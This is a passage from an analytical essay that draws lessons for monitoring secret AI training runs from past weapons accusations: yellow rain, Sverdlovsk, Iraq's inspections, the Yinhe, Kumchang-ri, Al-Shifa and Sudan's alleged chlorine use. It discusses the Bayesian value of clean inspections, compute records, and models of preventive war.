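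Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, suggested in 1983 that the spots were the faeces of wild honeybees. The pollen in them came from local plants, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. No two spots contained the same mixture of pollen, which would be strange for a factory product. In March 1984 Seeley, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and a Thai colleague watched honeybees in northern Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high to be seen easily. When the researchers showed bee faeces on leaves to Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, some identified it as the poison. Villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had made the same mistake in 1976, when there was no war there and no Americans were interviewing them.

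Bees could not have killed anyone, so the discovery did not explain what had made people ill. From late 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments rechecked the earlier interviews. One man who had claimed to see an attack on a village had been fighting in a distant jungle at the time. When the team asked him about this, he said he had heard about the attack from others. The team investigated 36 suspected new attacks in about half a year and found no medical evidence of chemical weapons in any. Only five of the 217 people interviewed by 1984 described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report to Congress. The government never published the team's negative conclusions, and outsiders learned of them from declassified telegrams.

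### The case for the accusation

Some of the original analysts still stood by the charge when Tucker wrote in 2001. Robert Foord, who directed scientific and weapons research at the CIA, set out their case in a 1989 memo to the agency's deputy director (Foord, in *CBW in Southeast Asia ("Yellow Rain")*). He argued that trichothecenes were only one of several poisons in use and had attracted too much attention. He said that scientists at three universities had found trichothecenes, and that only two of the five positive environmental samples contained bee pollen. He also wrote that the original Cambodian leaf had no yellow spots, although Tucker says it did. Foord conceded that most positive results came from one laboratory, because "funds were not available for duplicate analysis", even though the charge was against a nuclear superpower.

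Defenders also attributed the negative tests to delay. A Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week, and the government laboratories had tested most samples months after the alleged attacks. But Minnesota received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack. The toxin may have lasted longer in that sample because it was a powder, but in that case the Army and Porton Down should probably have found it too.

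A better argument is that people reported poison only where Soviet-backed armies were fighting rebels, though honeybees had lived in the region for centuries. Katz and Singer compiled 766 alleged attacks from 8,529 pages of declassified documents and other sources. They found that refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60% of the time. They conclude that somebody used lethal chemicals or toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but they cannot identify the substance, the supplier or the purpose. The paper discloses that Katz was a consultant to the State Department.

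The match is evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, because a village under bombardment has aircraft overhead and sick or injured people on the ground whatever the aircraft are dropping. The paper's method is also open to question. Katz and Singer sort the evidence into blocks and score how strongly each supports an attack, a natural cause or a fabrication, which they define to include honest confusion. They score the detailed descriptions of attacks as strong support for real attacks and no support for the other two, although mistaken people can give detailed descriptions too. They acknowledge that other analysts might choose different scores.

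In *Ignorance as Bias*, Hillmer and Yang (2017) object to a radio programme that they believe portrayed the Hmong as ignorant of their surroundings. The objection is partly fair, since a witness who mistakes bee faeces for poison has not imagined the deaths in her village. But the alternative explanation does not require anyone to have lied. Disease, smoke, explosions and tear gas could have caused the symptoms, and rumour could have connected them with the yellow spots.

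Very little evidence now supports Haig's specific charge that the Soviet Union supplied trichothecenes as weapons. Some use of other chemicals remains possible, although nobody recovered a confirmed chemical munition from Laos or Cambodia. The United States had not withdrawn the charge by 2008, when Meselson and Robinson published their review.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. People can catch anthrax, a bacterial disease of grazing animals, by eating infected meat, touching infected animals or breathing in spores. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, but American agencies blamed an accidental release of spores from a military laboratory in the city, which suggested that Moscow was violating the 1972 convention against biological weapons.

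Two Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States in 1988. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. Some of the American scientists who heard them, including Meselson, thought the account was plausible but needed more evidence, as they later acknowledged (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). In May 1992 the press quoted Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee then expressed doubt.

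Meselson and colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they worked from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the government had used to pay compensation. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some of whom had survived, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow zone about 4 km long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived there. Five of the people who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training that started on 2 April at an army base inside the zone. Farther along this line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, one of them 50 km away.

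Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along this line from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. on 2 April. It came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of the month. Meat would be very unlikely to produce such a pattern, since shoppers carry it home in every direction. Autopsies also indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores. According to Infection Control Today, a faulty filter let them escape.

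Washington was right about Sverdlovsk and wrong about yellow rain, so always believing its accusations would have led to one mistake and always doubting them to another. Judging by how plausible the Soviet denials sounded would not have helped either. Moscow blamed the toxins in Southeast Asia on elephant grass that it said the Americans had planted in Vietnam, an explanation scientists called far-fetched. Its false story that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak was much more convincing.

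The Soviet Union had a huge secret biological weapons programme, so analysts in the yellow rain case were right to think it capable of breaking the convention. But they could infer little from this about whether one leaf from Cambodia carried a Soviet toxin. Similarly, an analyst who knew that China had hidden one training run would still have to work out whether the next unexplained data centre was being used for another hidden run.

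### From finding to commitment

Haig spoke thirteen months before the Army's own laboratory had a test it trusted. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, has defended going public early on the grounds that thousands of people could have died while the government waited for scientific proof. "The world is not a courtroom", he told Tucker. Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union had already rejected private protests under the previous administration. A government that suspected covert training would feel similar pressure to speak early, especially if it thought the run would finish within weeks. Tucker suggests a lower standard of proof for expressing concern than for imposing sanctions. This makes sense if the concern remains tentative, but Haig presented his as an established fact, and his successors had to defend it.

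Compute monitors could also repeat the mistake of talking only to witnesses if they examined only suspicious data centres. Trials on honest sites would guard against this, preferably without the analysts knowing which sites were honest. Informants may also have something to gain from helping the monitors, as did some of the refugees, who hoped that helping American interviewers would win them asylum.

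Secrecy would be a bigger problem than it was in the 1980s. Outside scientists could examine yellow rain because ABC News and Australian and Canadian officials gave them samples, and the decisive observation needed only a microscope. They would have no such access to evidence about a Chinese data centre, because Washington would classify the power readings to protect its methods and the company would treat its workloads as trade secrets. If both sides agreed to share the evidence, however, a digital record would be easier to check than a leaf sample, because ten laboratories could each have a perfect copy.

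Outsiders may also assume that secret evidence is stronger than it is. The government's only evidence when it named trichothecenes was one unconfirmed test. But according to Robinson and colleagues, specialists supposed it must have had excellent reasons, because trichothecenes seemed such poor weapons.

Caveats tend to disappear on the way from analysts to ministers, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a data centre is hiding a training run. She writes "probably" in her summary, the minister's briefing says "we assess", and the minister tells parliament "we know". A government that would impose sanctions only if it were more than 90% sure now seems to have grounds for them, without any new evidence. Caveats about compute would be especially easy to lose, because few ministers will explain in a speech that the finding assumes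 50% utilisation.

A government that has publicly accused another loses face if it withdraws the charge. Each time a problem emerged with the yellow rain theory, American officials added to the theory, saying that the pollen was a carrier, that the toxin had decayed, or that the best evidence was secret. The administration was still repeating the charge to Congress in 1987. A government that had imposed sanctions over a suspected training run, or resumed its own training in response, would find it even harder to admit a mistake. Military action, such as the 1998 American missile strike on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, cannot be undone. That strike also relied on a single unconfirmed sample.

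Even a government that wanted to correct its mistake might lack the evidence to do so. Investigators could reconstruct the Sverdlovsk outbreak more than a decade later because the graves, the pathologists' notes and the airport's wind records had survived. A data centre that routinely deletes its logs after a few months may leave no comparable evidence.

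## Why an accused state struggles to prove its innocence

A dispute over a secret weapon can end if the accuser finds it or a guilty state confesses, but an innocent state can only open one place after another to inspection. Each empty place reduces suspicion only to the extent that a search there would have found evidence of a weapon. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons in 1991 but still could not prove it in 2003. In the 1990s, suspicions about a Chinese ship and a North Korean tunnel were much easier to clear up because each concerned a single place that inspectors could search.

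### What an empty room is worth

Bayes' rule applies to clean visits as well as to alarms. If $p$ is the probability of a violation before a visit, and $d$ the chance that the visit would find one, then finding nothing changes the probability to

$$P(V \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular building in western China houses a secret cluster of a thousand chips. Inspectors with full access to the building would find the cluster 95% of the time if it were there, so a clean inspection lowers the probability to about 2%. Now suppose Washington instead thinks there is a 30% chance that such a cluster exists somewhere in China, and this building is one of many places it could be. If the cluster exists, the same inspection might have only a 5% chance of finding it, so a clean result lowers the probability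 only to about 29%. The inspection can therefore largely clear China of the accusation about the building, but not of the broader one.

A suspicious government can also discount an inspection that finds nothing by supposing that the host moved the chips the night before. That is sometimes reasonable, but it can't justify ignoring every such inspection. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure of a violation and thinks there is a 30% chance that a search will prove it. Her 60% has to equal the average of her beliefs after a find and after no find, weighted by the probability of each outcome, so if the search fails she should drop to $0.3/0.7 \approx 43\%$. If she stays at 60%, she must have thought the search was useless, so she had no good reason to demand it.

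### Iraq's duty to declare

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. Iraq was given 15 days to declare what it had, and international inspectors would supervise the destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took charge of the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq could not freely export oil until it had complied, so the burden of proof lay with Iraq from the start.

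Iraq's first declarations were false. It admitted to some of its missiles and chemical weapons but hid its nuclear and biological programmes. Duelfer (2010), who was deputy head of UNSCOM and later led the American search for Iraq's weapons, recalls that Iraq gave inspectors minimal access at first. Within weeks it had refused them entry to sites known to contain weapons materials.

The inspectors were more thorough than Saddam Hussein had expected. In July 1991 he told Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law who ran his weapons programmes, to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. No inspector watched, and the Iraqis did not keep adequate records. Iraq had destroyed most of what the Security Council wanted it to give up, along with the evidence it needed to prove this. Amir al-Saadi, a presidential adviser, later said the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

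From then on, the inspectors could not fully account for what Iraq had made. They could estimate the total from import records and factory capacity, then subtract what Iraq had used in war and what they had seen destroyed. Iraq said it had destroyed the remainder itself. This was largely true, but Iraq would have said the same if it had hidden the remainder.

### Confessions that raised suspicion

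On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials feared what he would tell the UN and withdrew the denial. They also directed Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, to Kamel's chicken farm, where he found boxes of documents about the weapons programmes.

Soldiers had taken the boxes there by truck after Kamel fled, having already burned about a quarter of the documents, but the officials blamed Kamel for hiding them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the lids, as though somebody had thrown dirt over the boxes to make them look long forgotten. The Iraqi government saw the handover as a gesture of goodwill, but UNSCOM concluded that the top of the regime had organised years of deception. It began searching the security services' offices for documents, and Iraq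 learned that telling inspectors more led to more inspections.

Kamel told his UN interviewers in Jordan that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American and British officials later cited his defection as evidence of how well Iraq could hide things, but seldom mentioned that he had said this.

Two discoveries in 1998 ended Iraq's remaining cooperation. One was that laboratory tests found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with any chemical agent. American tests confirmed the result, but French and Swiss tests were inconclusive, and Iraq accused the Americans of tampering with the samples. Al-Saadi said afterwards that Iraqi officials then lost faith in UNSCOM and decided that nothing they did would ever be enough.

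Then in July inspectors at air force headquarters found a list of the chemical bombs that Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it out of the chief inspector's hands. According to the head of Iraq's monitoring office, the government feared that Iran would use such papers to sue for reparations. Although this motive had nothing to do with hidden weapons, the list was relevant to whether Iraq had any. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the list showed 6,500 fewer bombs dropped than Iraq had declared. The missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

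Iraq stopped cooperating, the inspectors left in December 1998, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. UN weapons inspectors did not return for four years, so no one could say with confidence what Iraq had done in that time.

### More than nine hundred inspections

The inspectors returned in November 2002, under a resolution that gave them immediate access to any site. Blix's organisation, UNMOVIC, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the war, and the IAEA had done 218 at 141 sites by early March. The inspectors found some empty chemical warheads and a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that could fly farther than 150 km. Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision. The inspectors found no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons, and on 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear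 programme.

Meanwhile, inspectors still could not reconcile the accounts from 1991. Iraq's new declaration, about 12,000 pages long, mostly repeated old information. Iraq said it had poured its anthrax into the ground in 1991 and offered to prove it by analysing the soil. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure how much had been poured there. Blix warned the Security Council not to conclude that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but said he could not rule them out.

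How far the inspections should have reduced suspicion depends less on their number than on where the inspectors went. Many visits were to factories they already knew, where Iraq would have been foolish to hide anything. Intelligence agencies also gave them tips about other sites. Blix said after the invasion that only three of these tips had led his inspectors to anything, and none to weapons of mass destruction.

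Suppose a government began 90% sure that Iraq had hidden stockpiles, and 30 tips then failed to lead to any. If each tip had a 20% chance of leading to stockpiles that existed, the chance of all 30 failing was $0.8^{30} \approx 0.1\%$, and the government should have ended up about 1% sure. If each tip had only a 5% chance, it should have ended up 66% sure. The more a government trusted its tips, the more their failure should have lowered its suspicion. The calculation treats the tips as independent, which they would not be if most came from one bad source or if Iraq knew about the visits in advance.

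The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003, before the inspectors had finished.

### What the invaders found

The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people under American command, then searched the country. Its members could enter any building, read captured files and question imprisoned ministers. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the report it published in 2004, concludes that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and showed no credible sign of producing more afterwards. Saddam ended the nuclear programme the same year, and the biological programme lasted until about 1995. The group also found plausible innocent explanations for the activity at the ammunition depots that had looked most suspicious before the war.

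Even so, the group could not account for everything. Iraq had declared 157 biological bombs, and the group found good evidence that at least 132 had been destroyed. Fragments of up to 25 others may still be in the ground. The group also had no clear record of what happened to the biological agent that Iraq had made in bulk, partly because the people who disposed of it had lied for years. If investigators with free access to the country could not complete the accounts, Iraq could hardly have done so for Blix, even if it had been completely honest from November 2002.

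Iraq was innocent only of the main charge. Its Al Samoud 2 missile broke the rules, its intelligence service had secret laboratories for testing poisons, and several of Saddam's ministers believed he meant to restart the weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Those ministers were prisoners who might face trial, so they had reason to shift blame onto Saddam but little reason to invent weapons plans they might have to answer for.

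### How the analysts went wrong

An official American estimate in October 2002 said that Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, mobile germ factories and a revived nuclear programme. In February 2004, President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, to explain why the intelligence had been mistaken. The commission wrote to him that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of" their pre-war judgments.

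*Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Iraq, does not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 war they discovered a much larger programme than any agency had imagined. Given that history, they reasonably guessed that Iraq was still hiding something. But the guess became a presumption, and they began to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

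The clearest example is a consignment of aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy. Most intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. Iraq said they were for small artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had shown to inspectors in 1996. But because Iraq had a record of deception, analysts called its explanation a cover story and took it as further evidence that Iraq was lying. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets.

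A similar failure affected the claim about germ factories. Nearly all of it came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his story too much weight because it fitted what they already believed. Doubts about Curveball later spread inside the agencies, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove doubtful material from the speech he would give to present the case to the UN.

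*Case Study* reports no evidence that politicians pressed analysts to change their conclusions. The finding is narrow, because the commission had no mandate to examine how politicians later used those conclusions. Still, it suggests that an honest analyst can, without political pressure, set a standard of proof that an innocent state cannot meet.

Secrecy in Baghdad was partly to blame. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew of some of the decisions to halt work and destroy stocks. The commission thought doubts would have lingered even if an American spy had reached one of these advisers.

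### Why Iraq behaved as if it were guilty

The usual explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran, and he still regarded Iran as his main enemy. If inspectors had proved he had none, Iran would have learned this too. RFE/RL's report on Duelfer's testimony to the US Senate describes a strategy of deliberate ambiguity, meant mainly to deter Iran. The ambiguity left many senior Iraqi officers unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons. One former minister told the Survey Group that Saddam's ego also kept him from admitting in public that the programme had come to nothing.

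But the evidence for a deliberate bluff is mostly indirect. The same minister said that Saddam never talked openly about bluffing, and his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid said that he never discussed deception as a policy. Iraq also said officially for years that it had no banned weapons, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a neighbour to fear them. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied captured Iraqi records, puts less weight on bluffing. She argues that Iraqi leaders feared punishment if they admitted to past lies, and had trouble getting their own officials to carry out disclosure.

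The Survey Group's interviews give her view a good deal of support. The ministry in charge of weapons factories hid some of its imports from Iraq's own monitoring office because it thought the office was slowing it down. Employees signed statements, on pain of death, that they had no forbidden documents at home, which discouraged anyone who did have them from handing them over. In 1998 Saddam set up a committee to purge factories of records from the old programmes, and it destroyed papers that might have embarrassed him but might also have helped to clear him.

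Other evasions protected secrets that had nothing to do with weapons. When inspectors came, security officers hid Saddam's orders, staff lists, financial records and anything about his family. Saddam built many palaces partly so that nobody would know where he slept, and he did not want foreigners mapping them. He had some reason for this, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that intelligence agents had worked under cover on UN inspection teams.

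An outside analyst could see the locked door and the hour's delay at the gate, but not the motive. Suppose a dictatorship with banned weapons obstructs inspectors 95% of the time, and one without them does so 70% of the time, for the reasons above. Obstruction then multiplies the odds of hidden weapons by only about 1.4. Full cooperation would be stronger evidence, because it divides the odds by six. Duelfer had expected to find more weapons than he did, but PBS (2004) reports that he called the readmission of inspectors a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles.

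### A ship that could be searched

In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, ingredients of mustard gas and nerve agents, to Iran. China checked the cargo list and denied the claim. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which could not dock and waited in international waters near the Gulf for about three weeks.

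The two governments eventually agreed that Saudi officials, with American technical advisers, would search the cargo at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. The searchers opened the containers the Americans most suspected and then went through the rest of the cargo, more than 600 containers in all. On 4 September China, Saudi Arabia and the United States confirmed that neither chemical was on board.

These were close to ideal conditions for proving innocence. The charge named two substances, one ship and one voyage. The searchers could look everywhere, and the crew could hardly have thrown containers overboard with the US Navy watching. Anyone who still believed the original intelligence would have had to suppose that the chemicals had left the ship at an earlier port, or that China had planned to load them but never did.

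The dispute continued after the visit had settled the facts. China demanded an apology and compensation for the delay, but the United States gave neither, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources. Chinese officials and newspapers still cite the Yinhe as an example of American bullying based on false evidence. If China were accused over a data centre, its government would probably remember the case and might conclude that agreeing to a search brings no reward.

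### A tunnel with nothing in it

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Four years later American intelligence agencies saw thousands of people digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 km away, and suspected it was for a secret reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. The *New York Times* reported the suspicion in August 1998.

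North Korea said the site at Kumchang-ri was for national security and asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect it. After months of talks, the United States promised more food aid, including 100,000 tonnes linked to a potato-growing project. American officials insisted that the aid was not a payment for access, but few people believed them. An American team visited in May 1999 and found a large set of empty tunnels. The State Department reported that there was no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. It added that North Korea could adapt them for such a purpose with major changes. A second team went back a year later and found nothing new.

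Some critics pointed out that North Korea had had nine months to clear out the site. But the delay mattered less than it would have for a roomful of papers, because a reactor needs a large chamber, heavy shielding and a lot of cooling water, and traces of these are hard to remove from solid rock.

The visit to Kumchang-ri preserved the 1994 agreement for a few years. It could not make the United States trust North Korea in general, because finding an empty tunnel at one site gave no evidence about what might be in a building elsewhere. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the agreement collapsed. North Korea denied the accusation at the time but showed an enrichment plant to visiting American scientists in 2010.

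### What a data centre can show

Some accusations about compute would resemble the one about Kumchang-ri. If Washington claims that a warehouse contains 2,000 undeclared chips, inspectors can go and look. The racks, power lines and cooling equipment for 2,000 chips are bulky, so a company would struggle to remove every sign of them in a few days.

An accusation about what the chips did last spring is more like the one about Iraq's anthrax. A chip used in April for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The trained model is also easy to hide. The 70-billion-weight model from the opening section, whose training would reach MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a memory card. Inspectors who searched the building would learn almost nothing about whether such a card existed.

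The accused company cannot show directly that it did no training, but it can account for what its chips did instead. For a large site, that account has to be nearly complete. In a year, 10,000 H100s at half their peak speed perform about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so a training run of $10^{24}$ operations would take only 0.6% of their time. Good records for 99% of the year would still leave enough time for such a run.

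The accuser also has to be able to trust the records. A company that first opens its logs after an accusation has had plenty of time to rewrite them, just as the Iraqis had time to arrange the boxes at the chicken farm. The hashes that Cankaya proposes would help, because the monitor would already hold them and a rewritten record would not match. But nobody can produce such hashes for work done before the monitoring began, so a state accused over an earlier period would be in roughly the same position as Iraq in 1991.

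With good records, a clean check can be very persuasive. If a forbidden run would show up in 500 separate hourly records and the monitor examines a random 1% of all records, the chance of missing all 500 is $0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$. A clean result would then reduce a 30% suspicion to about 0.3%, lower than the level after the building visit at the start of this section. This figure assumes that the records cover all the site's chips, and it doesn't account for an undeclared second site.

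Storing saved copies of a model during training need not be expensive. A full copy of a 70-billion-weight model, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, takes up roughly a terabyte. One copy an hour for 60 days would fill about 50 large hard drives, which would cost very little compared with the chips. But companies would have to start keeping the copies before they needed them, and most have no reason to keep so many.

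The greater difficulty is that the records contain secrets. A Chinese company could prove its innocence most quickly by handing everything over, but that would include the weights of its best models, its training methods and its customers' data. Anyone who stole the weights would get the benefit of the whole training run. Cankaya's sealed on-site computers would release only a result in a form that both sides had agreed on beforehand. If they worked as designed, they would protect a commercial company fairly well. They may not satisfy an army, which might consider even the number of chips at a site, or the hours when they are busy, to be secret.

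A state that had never trained a forbidden model might still refuse to open a data centre because it used the site to design missiles or read intercepted messages. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors of nuclear programmes can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, and that a compute agreement could also define refusal as a procedural violation. The second approach seems safer. Iraq repeatedly and openly broke the rules on access, but it was a mistake to treat this as proof that it had banned weapons. If a treaty set a separate penalty for obstruction, the United States could respond to a refusal without first having to claim that it knew how the chips were being used.

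## When suspicion leads to sanctions or attack

A government that cannot get a clear answer about a rival's data centres may decide to act without one. If it believes that a secret training run would make the rival permanently stronger, even a modest chance that one is under way can seem to justify sanctions, sabotage or a missile strike. Such preventive action aims to stop a rival from gaining an advantage, whereas preemptive action responds to an attack that seems imminent. Governments often describe preventive attacks as preemptive, because international law is more tolerant of self-defence against an imminent attack.

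### A promise that nobody can enforce

War is destructive, so two governments that know each other's strength should normally be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes fail even when both are rational and well informed. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to behave moderately later, but no world government can enforce the promise, and the state's new strength will let it demand more.

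In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize every year, and the rising state makes the demands. Its chance of winning a war is $p_1$ this year and a higher figure, $p_2$, in every later year. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much a state values next year's share compared with this year's. $C$ is the cost of war to the declining state, in units where the whole prize for one year is worth 1. The declining state does better to attack now when

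$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > C(1-\delta)^2.$$

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to go from 30% to 80%, $\delta$ is 0.9 and a war costs each side 1. The condition holds easily, since 0.42 is more than 0.01. Holding the whole prize for ever is worth 10, so a declining state that fights now expects $0.7 \times 10 - 1 = 6$. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state can demand 90%, and the declining state will accept the other 10% because a war would then get it no more. Those later shares are worth 0.9 today, so waiting brings at most 1.9.

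A permanent bargain would suit both states better. A 65% share every year is worth 6.5 to the declining state, and the other 35% is worth 3.5 to the rising state, which expects only 2 from a war. But both states know today that the rising state could break the bargain next year and take 90%.

No one in this example has misread anyone else's intentions. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not because it expects an attack later. He thinks this kind of fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

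If Washington or Beijing believed that the other's training run would lead to lasting dominance, it would have little reason to trust a promise not to use that dominance. But the model also gives a reason for restraint. If the declining state would lose 100 in a war, it will accept any terms, because giving up the entire prize forever means losing only 10. Fear of nuclear war should therefore deter both governments from attacking, unless one of them thinks it faces destruction anyway or finds a way to attack that would do it less harm.

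### Attacking because nothing was found

Fearon's declining state can see its rival growing, but a secret training run might give no such warning. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. The threat of preventive war deters investments that rivals can see, and peace holds. If rivals can't see the investment, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal a finished weapon. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. They have a window to do so because the investment takes time to pay off, as the political science blog Duck of Minerva explains in its summary of the model.

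In a much simplified version of the game, with invented payoffs, a state chooses whether to build a weapon in secret. Building lowers its payoff by 2, success raises it by 10 and an attack by its rival lowers it by 4. The rival catches half of all secret programmes and attacks whenever it catches one. An attack always stops the weapon but lowers the rival's payoff by 2, while a finished weapon lowers the rival's payoff by 10.

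If the rival attacked only when it had proof, the state's expected gain from building would be $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 4 - 2 = 1$, so it would build, and the rival would have good reason to attack without proof. But if the rival attacked every time, building would be pointless, so the state would not build and the attacks would achieve nothing. In equilibrium, the state builds one time in three, and the rival attacks one time in three when it finds nothing.

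In 18 pairs of states in this position, six of the suspects would build, and their rivals would catch and attack three of them. In the other 15 cases the rivals would find nothing but still attack five times, and four of those attacks would hit a state that was building nothing. Monitors in this game never raise false alarms. The four innocent states would be attacked because their rivals know that finding nothing is only weak evidence that a state isn't building.

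The rival makes more mistakes when it loses less by attacking. If an attack lowered its payoff by 1 instead of 2, it would be willing to strike at a 10% chance of guilt instead of 20%, and nine in ten of its attacks without evidence would hit innocent states. Better monitoring can prevent these attacks. Once the rival catches more than about 57% of secret programmes, building one is no longer worthwhile for the state, even if the rival never attacks without proof. The state stops building, so the rival has no reason to attack on suspicion.

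Governments don't decide on war at random, so the one-in-three chance is better read as the suspect's uncertainty about what its rival will do. The model also relies on the rival knowing roughly how likely a secret programme is. Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the invasion of Iraq, where American analysts had badly overestimated that likelihood.

### One soil sample

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles hit training camps in Afghanistan and the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said the factory was involved in making the nerve agent VX and had links to Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Sudan until 1996.

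Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory months earlier. A laboratory reported that it contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX. Al-Shifa made medicines for people and animals and had a UN-approved contract to supply Iraq, but officials said at first that they knew of no commercial products from the factory. They also did not know that its owner was Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born businessman who had bought it earlier that year.

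The evidence showed only that one laboratory had found EMPTA in one sample. Officials had to infer that the result was correct, that the chemical came from the factory, that the factory had it for use in weapons and that bin Laden was involved. Even if each inference had an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all four were right would be $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$.

A chemist hired by Idris later tested samples from the site and found no EMPTA, but Idris paid for the tests and they came after the bombing, so they do not settle the matter either. The United States opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. It had also frozen about $24 million of Idris's money, but when he sued, it released the money rather than defend the freeze in court. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 2001, noted in its 2004 report that no independent evidence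 had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. President Bill Clinton and his senior advisers told the commission that they still believed they had made the right decision.

The CIA had held the soil sample for months before the strike, so the sample alone did not cause it. The embassy bombings made the government want to retaliate, and the sample helped put Al-Shifa on the list of targets. The bombings also made missing a threat seem much worse, though the soil evidence had not changed since July. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, told the commission that he had worried about sparing the factory and then seeing nerve gas used in the New York subway. A compute monitor's files would also contain old, unresolved findings, and a government that wanted to respond to an AI disaster might pick a target from them.

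### Sanctions on secret evidence

In 2025 the United States again accused Sudan over chemical weapons. Sudan's army had been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. In January 2025 the *New York Times* reported, citing American officials, that the army had used chemical weapons at least twice, apparently chlorine gas. On 24 April the State Department formally determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. It announced the determination on 22 May, and sanctions restricting American exports to Sudan and the country's access to US government credit took effect in late June.

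The announcement did not name the chemical or say where the army had used it, and the US government published no evidence. Sudan denied the charge, and its officials brought up Al-Shifa. Outsiders could then establish only that the US government had reached a conclusion, and had to trust that it had good reasons.

Some public evidence came later, in October 2025, when the broadcaster France 24 published an investigation of images showing chlorine containers near an oil refinery north of Khartoum that the army had been trying to recapture. It traced one container to a Sudanese company that had imported chlorine, supposedly to treat drinking water. This makes the accusation considerably more plausible, and other people can check the images. Chlorine poses much the same difficulty as AI chips, because lawful water treatment and a chemical attack can use the same supplies.

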